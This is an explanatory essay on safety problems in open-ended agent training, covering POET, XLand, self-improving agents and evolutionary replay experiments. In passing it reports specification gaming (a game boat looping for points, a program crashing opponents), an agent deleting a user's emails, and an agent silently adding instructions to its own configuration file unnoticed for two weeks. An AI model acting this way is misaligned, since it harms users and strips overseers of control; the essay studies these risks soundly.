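# Safety problems peculiar to open-ended agent training

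## How open-ended training works

Open-ended training is a family of machine-learning methods in which the set of tasks or agents keeps growing and changing, with no fixed end point. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a simulated robot or a game player. Most training, by contrast, gives the agent one task or a fixed set of tasks and stops once performance is good enough.

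The idea comes from artificial life research, where researchers try to reproduce in software what evolution did in nature. Evolution produced both the problem of reaching high leaves and the giraffe that solves it, and it has kept producing new problems and solutions for more than a billion years. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied the comparison to machine learning. They argued that nobody can write the full curriculum by hand because nobody knows which intermediate skills lead from today's systems to general intelligence, and that an algorithm might do better by writing its own.

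### The parts and the loop

A typical system starts with a task generator, which produces levels. A level is one concrete environment, such as a single maze or obstacle course. The agent acts in a level according to its policy, a learned rule for choosing actions that is usually a neural network. The learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the reward, a number computed from what happens in the level. A selection rule determines which levels and agents the system keeps using, and an archive stores earlier ones so that the system can build new ones from them or compare new ones against them.

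Open-ended training repeats a loop of generating levels, training on them, selecting among the results, and storing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, already has the agent, the policy and the reward. The open-ended version adds feedback, so that the agent's current ability influences which tasks it meets next.

The archive matters because it keeps stepping stones, which are intermediate results that later make a better one reachable, often without resembling it. An early method called novelty search took this idea to an extreme. It ignored the goal and selected individuals only for behaving differently from everything in the archive, yet it solved mazes in which heading straight for the exit leads to a dead end.

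### One cycle of POET

POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, is small enough to follow step by step. Its agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world, with four motors at the hips and knees and ten range-finders for sensing the ground ahead. A walker gains reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body and for motor effort, and loses 100 for a fall. It solves a level when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one level and one agent. A run begins with a single pair, made up of a flat level and an agent whose network has random weights.

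At set intervals, POET makes new levels from existing ones. Any level whose own agent scores 200 or more can become a parent. POET copies it and changes some of the numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. It makes up to 512 children, gives each a copy of its parent's agent, and runs that agent on the new level. It then discards any child on which the agent scores below 50, as too hard to learn from yet, or above 300, as too easy.

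POET then ranks the remaining child levels by novelty, measured as the average distance between the numbers describing a child and those describing its five nearest neighbours among all current and past levels. Working down the ranking, it tests every current agent on each child, pairs the child with the best one, and checks again that the score falls within the band. It adds a few children to the list and removes the oldest pairs when the list is full.

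Meanwhile, each agent trains on its own level. POET makes 512 randomly perturbed copies of the agent's weights θ, scores each copy, and shifts θ towards the perturbations that scored well. θ changes by (α/nσ) Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ, where E is the score, εᵢ is the i-th random perturbation, σ its size, n the number of copies and α the learning rate. Another reinforcement-learning algorithm could replace this one.

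The last step is transfer. At intervals, POET tests the agents from all the other levels on each level, both as they are and after one training step there. If the best of them outperforms the level's current agent, it replaces that agent. In three runs with about 19,000 such comparisons each, roughly half of the comparisons led to a replacement.

Transferring agents between levels can improve them in ways no designer planned. In one case, an agent had learned to cross level ground by shuffling without fully standing up, which works but is slow. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of that level with small stumps, where a copy of the agent kept tripping until, several hundred iterations later, it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the original level, where further training brought its score to 349. The original agent, trained for 3,000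 iterations without the transfer, reached 309 and never stood up.

Wang and colleagues checked whether simpler methods could match POET on levels it had solved. Training from scratch on three of its hard levels gave best scores of only 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A conventional curriculum, which used the same amount of computation and raised the difficulty step by step towards a chosen target, often coped with the easiest class of targets but fell well short on the harder ones. These comparisons favour POET somewhat, since every target was a level it had already solved. Stronger evidence comes from three further runs with transfer switched off, which created and solved no levels in the hardest class. This evidence is still limited to a handful of runs in one simple walking domain.

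### XLand, benchmarks and random levels

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a related loop that DeepMind ran on a far larger space of tasks, called XLand. Each task combines a three-dimensional world, a game, and the policies of the other players. The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Worlds of nine by nine tiles alone allow more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and the relations combine into more than 10³⁷ distinct two-player games. Most of these tasks are useless to a given agent at a given time, so a filter tries each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It admits the task if the agent seldom scores high but reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly. The thresholds change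 during training. DeepMind evaluated the agents by the distribution of their scores across many tasks instead of a single average, and also tested them on hand-written games left out of training.

Unlike in open-ended training, a system trained on a fixed benchmark has little more to learn from it once it reaches the target. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, set one target for a whole research field, and by 2015 neural networks had begun to beat people on it.

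Open-ended training is easy to confuse with drawing random levels from a fixed distribution, but it adapts the choice of tasks to the agent. A random maze generator can supply new mazes forever, but its mixture of easy and hard mazes stays the same as the agent improves, so the agent learns nothing from a growing share of them. When Stooke and colleagues removed the adaptive choice of tasks in XLand and kept everything else, performance fell by about 65%.

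Open-ended training also changes how developers can assess distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. With a fixed generator, developers can describe before training what the agent will see, and judge later situations against that description. In POET or XLand, the mixture of levels depends on how the run goes. Developers know the space the levels come from, but they have to check the record afterwards to find out which parts of that space the agent practised on.

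### A definition by prediction

"Open-ended" was long a loose word. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal test that turns on what an observer can predict. A system puts out a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be levels, policies or scientific papers. After seeing the first t of them, the observer has a statistical model of what will come. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that model when it predicts a later artifact X_T, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

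- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at time t will always find something harder to predict further on.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts any given later artifact better.

A television showing random noise fails the test for novelty, although no two of its pictures are alike. Every picture comes from the same distribution, so the hundredth is no harder to predict, on average, than the tenth. If someone keeps switching to new channels, each with an unrelated kind of noise, the observer may be surprised each time. This fails the test for learnability, because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

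Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them. An alien that knew vastly more about aerospace could understand every design but would find none of them new. The system would be open-ended for an engineering student, who could find the designs new and also learn from them. A system whose output outgrows human understanding therefore stops being open-ended for humans, even if it keeps producing designs.

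Whether a training process counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, a later DeepMind agent, was trained in a second version of XLand with 25 billion task variants, and its training produced a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the agent. Hughes and colleagues judge these open-ended to a human observer for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off. POET should also run out of novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain that its few parameters can describe. A training process with no planned end can therefore stop producing anything new to an observer. The definition is also strict, because each additional artifact has to improve the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest a version that tolerates occasional exceptions.

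### Language models and learned worlds

By the same test, a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned the distribution of that text has nothing new to expect. But as a component of an open-ended system, such a model supplies guidance that older systems lacked. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up to the original, acknowledged that the first version still had trouble balancing creativity against optimization. Hughes and colleagues argue that models trained on human data capture roughly which variations people would find interesting, and can both propose changes and choose among them.

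Since then, language models have taken over much of the task writing. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes methods in which a language model writes the reward, the environment or the curriculum, and the robot then learns by reinforcement learning. In one of them, Eurekaverse, the model proposes increasingly difficult parkour courses, and the skills learned on them carry over to a real robot. Building environments for language-model agents is now a large enough subject to have its own survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

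*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the fullest demonstration in three-dimensional worlds. Its agent plays video games from the screen with keyboard and mouse. One copy of the language model Gemini sets a task that the agent can probably achieve from the current state of the game. Another watches the video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent then trains on its own scored attempts. In ASKA, a game it had never trained on, the agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds it succeeded on all of them. This result calls for some caution because the grader that measured the improvement had also supplied the training signal. A separate trial, in which Gemini also set the training tasks, is more reassuring. Under human instruction, the trained agent got much further through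 the game than the original had, and built a shelter within an hour.

The levels can now come from a world model, a neural network that produces the next view of a simulated world in response to each action. Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind describe the attraction as "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments" (IBTimes UK, *Genie 3 Is Here*). The SIMA Team had its agent practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, then tested it in generated natural landscapes. Scores rose on most of the test tasks, which mainly involved finding the way to an object, but the team calls the result preliminary. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion.

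Language models also modify the agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether they change the weights of the underlying model or the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that changes its scaffold. It rewrites its own code and keeps the variants in an archive, which accumulates agents instead of levels.

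Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as increasingly unpredictable by design, and often without a clear objective that a designer could adjust. Three claims about safety grow out of that description:

- Open-ended training yields capabilities and goals that nobody specified and nobody can predict.
- Safety evaluation cannot keep pace with an endless supply of new tasks.
- Safeguards work against the very open-endedness that makes the method useful.

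## How these safety problems differ from those of ordinary training

The three claims would matter less if they were equally true of ordinary training. Agents trained on one fixed task also surprise their developers and are hard to test and control. To see what open-ended training adds, it helps to find where in the process an agent's behaviour diverges from what people wanted.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) covers open-ended search, the wider family of evolutionary or gradient-based methods that keep looking for new results instead of one specified result. The paper divides the search process into three layers to examine its safety. Clune and Lehman had also worked on POET.

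### Three layers and two gaps

The *ideal objective* is what the designers want from the whole process. It includes safety even when nobody writes that down, since people who set out to build a general AI presumably don't want to harm anyone. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm actually applies, such as reward, novelty or survival. The *agent incentives* are what a trained agent in effect pursues.

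If the explicit incentives differ from the ideal objective, the designers have a specification problem, because the algorithm pushes towards something they did not want. Ecoffet and colleagues count a difference between the agent's incentives and the explicit ones as a robustness problem, because the agent's incentives can stop making sense once conditions differ from those of training. Assurance problems concern whether people can do something about either difference, for instance by working out what an agent is pursuing or by switching it off.

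*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses a similar scheme for machine learning in general, separating the ideal specification, the design specification that goes into the system, and the revealed specification, which is how the system behaves in the real world. But the behaviour seen so far can be consistent with more than one set of incentives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will score the same. Telling them apart requires a maze with blue doors and some other red objects.

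A cleaning robot illustrates the layers in a directed task, where the designers want one particular result. The ideal objective is a clean house with nothing broken and nobody hurt. The explicit incentive is a point for each gram of dirt collected. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that such a robot might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. This is a specification problem because the explicit incentive rewards that behavior.

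Suppose the designers then reward clean floors instead, and train the robot in homes where dirt is always darker than the floor. The robot may learn to scrub dark patches, in which case it will also scrub a dark rug. This is a robustness problem. Breaking a vase because nothing in training was fragile is also a robustness problem, but there the robot lacks knowledge and need not have a wrong goal. Robustness therefore covers more than the gap between explicit and agent incentives. Assurance is about whether the owner can find out why the robot keeps returning to the rug, and can stop it.

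An example of an open-ended case is a simulated world in which many agents compete for limited energy. Agents that run out disappear, and those that last leave slightly altered copies of themselves. The designers' ideal objective is capable agents that are safe and useful to people. The explicit incentive is to survive and leave copies, which has nothing to do with usefulness or with people. The agent incentives will be whatever helped an agent's ancestors survive and leave copies, perhaps gathering energy, guarding it, or taking it from weaker neighbours. In Tierra, an early system that worked roughly like this, self-copying programs competed in a shared computer memory. It began with one hand-written program, from which parasites evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which exploit the parasites.

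In such a world, the incentive never described what the designers want the agent to do, so the specification problem no longer resembles a loophole in a nearly correct reward. The robustness problem arises when the designers take an agent out of that world to do useful work and it keeps habits such as guarding energy. The assurance problem also grows if the search has designed the agents' networks, since researchers would have to interpret an architecture that no person designed.

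### Indirectness

Ecoffet and colleagues call this *indirectness* and make it their central point. In a directed search, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of what the designers want. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about which creative forces will eventually lead to something that satisfies the ideal objective. The designer sets the rules of a system of innovation rather than specifying a product, much as an economic regulator or a research funder does.

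This makes mistakes harder to correct. The cleaning robot's designers can add a penalty for spilling dirt and then check whether the spilling stops. In the survival world, a penalty for stealing energy changes which agents survive, and so changes what the survivors have to cope with. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to interventions in nature. Breeders trying to increase honey production ended up with "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant for. The paper also cites successes, such as breeding wolves into dogs and taming foxes in only 30 generations. But in both cases the breeders used a fairly direct incentive, selecting for the trait they wanted.

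Existing systems are also less indirect than the survival world. POET rewards its walkers for moving forward, which is what its designers wanted them to do, and only the rule that chooses new terrain is indirect. Hughes and colleagues even count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended, because its successive policies kept surprising expert players, who could still learn from them. Yet the rules of Go never changed, and AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning. A system can therefore be open-ended without being indirect. Indirectness is most worrying when designers hope that general intelligence will emerge from a process that does not explicitly reward it, as some designers of AI-generating algorithms do.

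### The argument from human evolution

There is one known case in which an indirect process did produce general intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if somebody had run it in order to obtain *beneficial* general intelligence, and reach a conclusion that is unusual in safety research. Their argument has three premises:

1. Pressure to survive and reproduce, which seems to encode nothing about beneficial intelligence, produced humans.
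2. Humans do not pursue reproduction as such. They pursue proxies for it, such as sexual desire, which they can now satisfy without having children.
3. Much of what people value, including love, justice, creativity and intellectual life, depends on this departure. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would get rid of these things as inefficient.

If all this is right, some divergence between explicit incentives and agent incentives may be desirable, although much other safety work treats it as a fault to remove.

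Survival pressure produced humans, but this shows only that it can. Evolution on Earth is a single run, and anyone able to ask about it must live in a run that produced intelligence. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports the view of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that the major transitions in evolution, such as the step from single cells to many-celled organisms, could easily not have happened. The paper also describes an alternative view, that each particular transition is a matter of luck but some transitions are bound to occur. On either view, a designer can't count on survival pressure to produce anything like a human.

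It is less obvious that humans have departed from evolution's incentives, because people measure this in different ways. One participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue, calls humanity an excellent example of alignment success, since the species has multiplied enormously. The other replies that hardly any individual tries single-mindedly to spread their genes. Both can be right, because a proxy may serve reproduction very well for a long time and still be a different goal. For safety, it matters which goal an agent has once conditions change, and by that measure humans have departed from evolution's incentives. This is still weak evidence about machines. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the same comparison, do not expect it to survive "intense scrutiny" and offer it mainly as an illustration, and the red-door maze illustrates the same point without relying on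 biology.

The premise about human values conflates evolved altruism with reason. Love of one's children is consistent with natural selection. Altruism can evolve among relatives and among individuals who return favours, as Boudry notes in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Ecoffet and colleagues' word "transcend" fits reason better. Reason once served reproduction, but people used it to question their own desires and build institutions with other aims.

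Even if all three premises are true, they give no reason to expect good values from a departure. Humans approve of how they turned out, but they judge it by the values they ended up with. In open-ended training, the designers are in evolution's position, and an agent that came to pursue something worthless to people could endorse its own values just as firmly. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include reproductive fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves accept that there is fairly strong support for the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent's capability and its goals can vary independently. Their example is a superintelligent machine that turns everything into paperclips, even though it could understand that the goal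 is trivial.

Moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, might supply what is missing. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if it is correct, search may be more likely to produce agents that reach the same moral judgments as humans by reasoning. But the argument also requires that the agents can discover moral truths, that these truths include some regard for humans, and that the agents act on what they discover. The last condition matters because the paperclip machine could know what is right and still make paperclips.

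A narrower version of the argument is much stronger. If the explicit incentive is only to survive, an agent that pursued it perfectly would be dangerous. Closing the gap between the explicit incentives and the agent's own therefore makes the agent safer only if the explicit incentives are worth pursuing.

### What survival pressure favours

In a survival world, much depends on the values that selection tends to produce. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection and will favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind Boudry's essay, that only blind selection has this tendency. Dogs also evolved by selection, but breeders mostly chose the friendly ones to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that the result could be a grave danger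 if AI systems came to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

The formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supports emphasising who does the selecting. It defines alignment as providing a service to humans that somewhat reduces an AI system's own replication. If humans reward aligned and self-directed systems equally, selection never favours alignment. Aligned systems may make humans more numerous or more capable, but every AI lineage shares that benefit, while only the aligned ones give up some replication to provide it. Alignment can spread if humans direct their rewards to aligned systems accurately enough. It dies out if that targeting is too poor, or if AI systems recover well enough from shocks without human help.

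The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. Open-ended training falls between the two. POET is close to the breeder end, since its designers wrote the selection rule, although no person reviews each choice. Tierra is closer to an ecosystem, but it ran inside a computer that its operators could switch off. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

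Boudry thinks the dangerous end is further off than Müller and his co-authors suggest (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026). They answer in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

### Differences in kind and in degree

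Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make the strongest case that open-ended systems have safety problems of their own. They say the challenges "differ qualitatively" from those of systems with bounded tasks, and they list ten contrasts. The goals of an open-ended system emerge from the process instead of being fixed. Its own activity keeps expanding the range of situations it faces, whereas distribution shift in ordinary systems is usually bounded. It also needs continuous evaluation, though a single or periodic evaluation may be enough for an ordinary system. Other contrasts concern how far people can predict outcomes, trace them to causes, and rely on fixed constraints.

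Much of this is also true of training with a fixed objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing. Another example is a program evolved to play tic-tac-toe, which won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. They worry more about errors that show up only over long periods or at large scale, such as recommendation systems that learn to serve extremist content because it holds some users' attention. DeepMind (2022) explains that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct.

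The contrast over objectives is also too sharp. Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, and AlphaGo meets that definition even though its objective is fixed. Sheth and colleagues also acknowledge that systems lie on a continuum and that several of the risks appear in weaker form in partly adaptive systems, so for those risks, at least, the difference is one of degree.

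A more useful way to sort the problems is to ask whether each would still occur if the designers had fixed the tasks, and any other agents the learner would meet, before training began. Those that would are ordinary training problems, though open-ended training may make them worse.

| Problem | If tasks and other agents were frozen from the start |
|---|---|
| The reward pays for the wrong thing | Remains |
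| The agent learns a proxy goal, such as red things instead of doors | Remains, and no new level will come along to expose it |
| Nobody can tell from the network what the agent is pursuing | Remains |
| The agent's own progress changes what it trains on next | Vanishes |
| The training tasks outgrow the safety tests | Vanishes |
| Nobody can reconstruct why the run produced a particular task | Vanishes |

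The problems that vanish all come from feedback between the agent and its supply of tasks. This is a difference in kind, but a narrower one than the ten contrasts suggest. The problems include safety certificates that can become invalid as new tasks arrive, which Sheth and colleagues formalize. This feedback is also why the test has to freeze the other agents. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved along with it even though the game stayed the same.

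The test gives different answers for two incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite, both involving OpenClaw, a widely used software agent. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after it had compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. That could happen with a single fixed task, so it provides little evidence about open-endedness. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Freezing the agent's configuration would have prevented this, but freezing its tasks would not. For systems that rewrite themselves, the test therefore has to cover changes to the agent as well as to its tasks.

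The test concerns the cause of a problem and doesn't show how to fix it. If the task generator is stopped halfway through a run, the agent keeps the skills and goals it has already acquired. The data used in ordinary training can also change over time. Hughes and colleagues point out that developers periodically retrain large models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own interactions with people. This loop is slower than POET's, and people choose much of what goes into it, but it also lets a system's past behaviour shape its later training.

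## Why the results of open-ended training are hard to predict

Feedback between an agent and its tasks makes a run hard to forecast in practice. Sheth and colleagues make a stronger claim, that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness itself. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. An open-ended system is novel by definition.
2. Novelty means that, whatever an observer has seen so far, some later outputs will be harder to predict than earlier ones.
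3. An observer who cannot predict the later outputs cannot rule out in advance that some of them will be harmful.

Their example is a system that produces a stream of scientific discoveries. Many are benign, but one might help someone make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can foresee at the start of the run which discoveries the system will make. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where people at least have reason to expect high-reward behaviour because the reward is fixed.

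The argument applies to a real system only while that system meets the definition, which AdA did for about a month. The later steps of the argument have bigger problems.

### An observer who keeps watching

The novelty condition concerns an observer who stopped learning at time t. Hughes and colleagues relate it to potential surprise, an idea from economics that describes how surprised someone would be by a future outcome if their view of the world hadn't changed since today. A developer who tests a system once and then relies on the result is in roughly the same position as this observer. A developer who keeps observing the system is better off, because under the learnability condition a longer record makes any given later output easier to predict.

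The definition doesn't specify how much an observer's predictions improve after seeing more outputs. As a made-up example, suppose the error in predicting output number T, after seeing the first t outputs, is 1 − t/T. After ten outputs, the error is 0.09 for the eleventh and 0.9 for the hundredth. The error rises with T and falls with t, so the system is both novel and learnable. Yet the error for the next output shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, so someone who keeps watching is hardly ever surprised by it.

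If the error is instead T − t/2, the system is also novel and learnable, but the error for the next output rises from 6 after ten outputs to 51 after a hundred. Each extra observation still improves the observer's predictions, but the outputs get harder to predict faster than the observer learns.

Both systems are open-ended, but a safety team would much prefer the first. The important questions are therefore how much warning an observer gets and whether it comes early enough to act on. Researchers can answer them only by measuring actual systems.

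Watching a system also has limits that the formulas leave out. People may not be able to study outputs as fast as the system produces them. Arguments from the definition also stop applying once people can no longer understand the outputs, which is when they have most reason to worry. Even someone who followed a program's whole training might never see a particular weakness. For example, Hughes and colleagues point out that an adversarial search found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

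### A mistake about averages

Sheth and colleagues argue from novelty to unpredictability by translating prediction error into probability. This works for a single output. A common measure of error is log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened, so a higher loss always means a lower probability. But the novelty condition is about *expected* loss, an average over chance. A higher expected loss does not imply a lower *expected* probability, so the paper's conclusion that some later output must have a lower expected probability does not follow.

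Suppose an observer predicts two outputs, A and B, over many runs of the same system:

| Output | Probability the observer gave to what happened | Mean probability | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 in every run | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.99 in 60% of runs, 0.01 in the other 40% | 0.60 | 1.85 |

B has the higher expected loss, so by the novelty condition it is the less predictable output. But it also has the higher expected probability, whereas the paper derives that it should have the lower one. The two averages rank the outputs differently because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, while raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only 0.68.

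The observer of B is badly overconfident, but the same reversal can occur with a perfectly calibrated observer. Suppose A has three equally likely results, while B has one result with probability 0.6 and a hundred rare ones that share the remaining 0.4 equally. B is then more predictable than A by mean probability (0.36 versus 0.33) but less predictable by mean log loss (2.52 versus 1.10).

The step is easy to repair by using the *geometric* mean of the probabilities, which does fall as expected log loss rises. In the table it is 0.50 for A and 0.16 for B. The formula is therefore wrong, but most of the worry remains. If anything, B is the more troubling case for safety, because its observer is usually right and has good reason to be confident, yet is completely wrong in two runs out of five.

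### Surprise and harm

The last step, from unpredictable outputs to harmful ones, does not follow from the definition alone. In POET, for example, no one could have predicted which gait a walker would develop, but a simulated walker cannot hurt anyone.

Sheth and colleagues define harm as a separate quantity, and nothing in the novelty condition connects it to prediction error. They acknowledge that a parallel formula for alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. Prediction error also depends on what the observer chooses to predict. Someone who scores predictions of terrain shape may keep finding POET surprising without learning anything about risk.

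If people cannot predict individual outputs, they need another basis for ruling out harm, such as a limit on what any output could do. POET's simulator provides that limit. A limit is much harder to find for a system that writes software or designs molecules, because the same space of possible outputs contains both useful and dangerous ones.

### Replaying evolution

Biologists have studied a version of the empirical question for decades. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again to see whether the result would resemble the original. He doubted that anything like humans would appear a second time, and thought that nobody could do the experiment.

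Researchers have now replayed evolution on a small scale. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews this work and notes that Gould described the replay in two ways: either evolution restarts from identical conditions and only chance differs, or the starting conditions differ slightly. In machine learning, the first would be equivalent to changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices), and the second to changing a setting or a starting agent.

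Lenski's experiment, the best known, began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all founded from a single clone and fed a little glucose. Over more than 65,000 generations, every population evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, meaning success at reproducing in those conditions. Mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at exactly the same place in the DNA. An observer could have predicted much about the other populations from watching one.

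But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium all along but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The population then grew several-fold. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 70,000 generations.

Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could restart the population from earlier points in its history. They did this thousands of times in all, from 16 points, and citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, nor among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations, according to the abstract of their 2008 paper, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency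 in the evolution of E. coli* (2008).

Later work suggests why. In the ancestor, the ability to use citrate was slightly beneficial, but mutants that had it lost out to rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. In the descendants of those rivals, the ability was harmful. Further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, at a time when competition had slackened. Some of these mutations seem to have helped the cells live on acetate, a waste product of using glucose. The mutations were steps towards using citrate, but selection did not favour them for anything to do with citrate.

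Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, criticize reading so much contingency into this case. They have a point, because Blount and colleagues report that other researchers did obtain new citrate-using bacteria, although it took prolonged and intense selection for that one ability. An outcome that is very improbable under one selection pressure can therefore be achievable under another. Similarly, a forecast of what training will produce under one reward or selection rule may be worthless once the rule changes.

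Across the 51 laboratory studies that Blount and colleagues survey, replicates usually resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in particular traits, and least in their genes. The effects of a population's history can also fade. In one experiment, researchers took clones from all twelve of Lenski's populations, which had evolved on glucose, and grew them on maltose, another sugar. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose but had nearly converged after 1,000 generations. Convergence seems to be weaker the longer populations have been apart and the more their past environments differed.

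Evolution in nature is similarly predictable in some ways and not in others. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, a 2010 paper that takes the opposite side from Gould, cites the rotary motor that drives a microbe's whip-like tail, which evolved independently in bacteria and archaea. But woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both live by digging grubs out of dead wood, and woodpeckers use their beaks while the aye-aye uses its fingers. Someone who knew the niche could have predicted that some animal would eat the grubs, but not how it would get them out.

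### Replays inside a computer

Software makes replays easier, since a program can start twice from exactly the same state. Taylor and Hallam, in *Replaying the Tape* (1998), did this with Cosmos, a system much like Tierra. In Cosmos, self-copying programs live on a 40-by-40 grid, collect energy to run their instructions, and die if they run short. Each of the 19 runs began with the same 64 ancestors and lasted 300,000 time steps, with only the random seed changed between runs.

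Taylor and Hallam tracked twelve measures, such as program length, the time a program takes to copy itself, and the diversity of the population. Five of them hardly changed in any run. For the other seven, they compared every pair of runs at ten points in time. They estimated that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. When they repeated the comparison using the change in each measure from one point to the next, nearly all the differences disappeared. The runs seemed to be evolving in the same way and at the same pace, with small differences accumulating until their results diverged.

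They drew a rule of thumb from this. If a repeat run has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, then the chance that n repeats all match it is at most (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 8. An experimenter who wants to be confident of seeing more than one kind of outcome should therefore do nine runs, the original and eight repeats, whereas Wang and colleagues' main comparison for POET used three.

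With ten samples per run, the test could have missed modest differences in pace. Taylor and Hallam also note that programs in Cosmos barely interact, and that chance may play a different part in worlds where programs interact more, as parasites do in Tierra.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami let populations of digital organisms adapt to one environment and then moved them to another. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. When the two environments were very different, adaptation was stronger and history had less effect than when they were similar. This suggests that an agent's past training may show most in tasks that resemble its old ones, where new training puts little pressure on old habits.

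### Forking a training run

Ecoffet and colleagues propose applying the method to modern open-ended search. An experimenter would run a search for a fixed time, save its complete state, and continue from there in many copies that differ only in their random seeds. The spread among the copies would measure how much the outcome still depended on chance at that point. Repeating this from several points in the search would show when an outcome stopped depending on chance, as the frozen samples did for citrate use.

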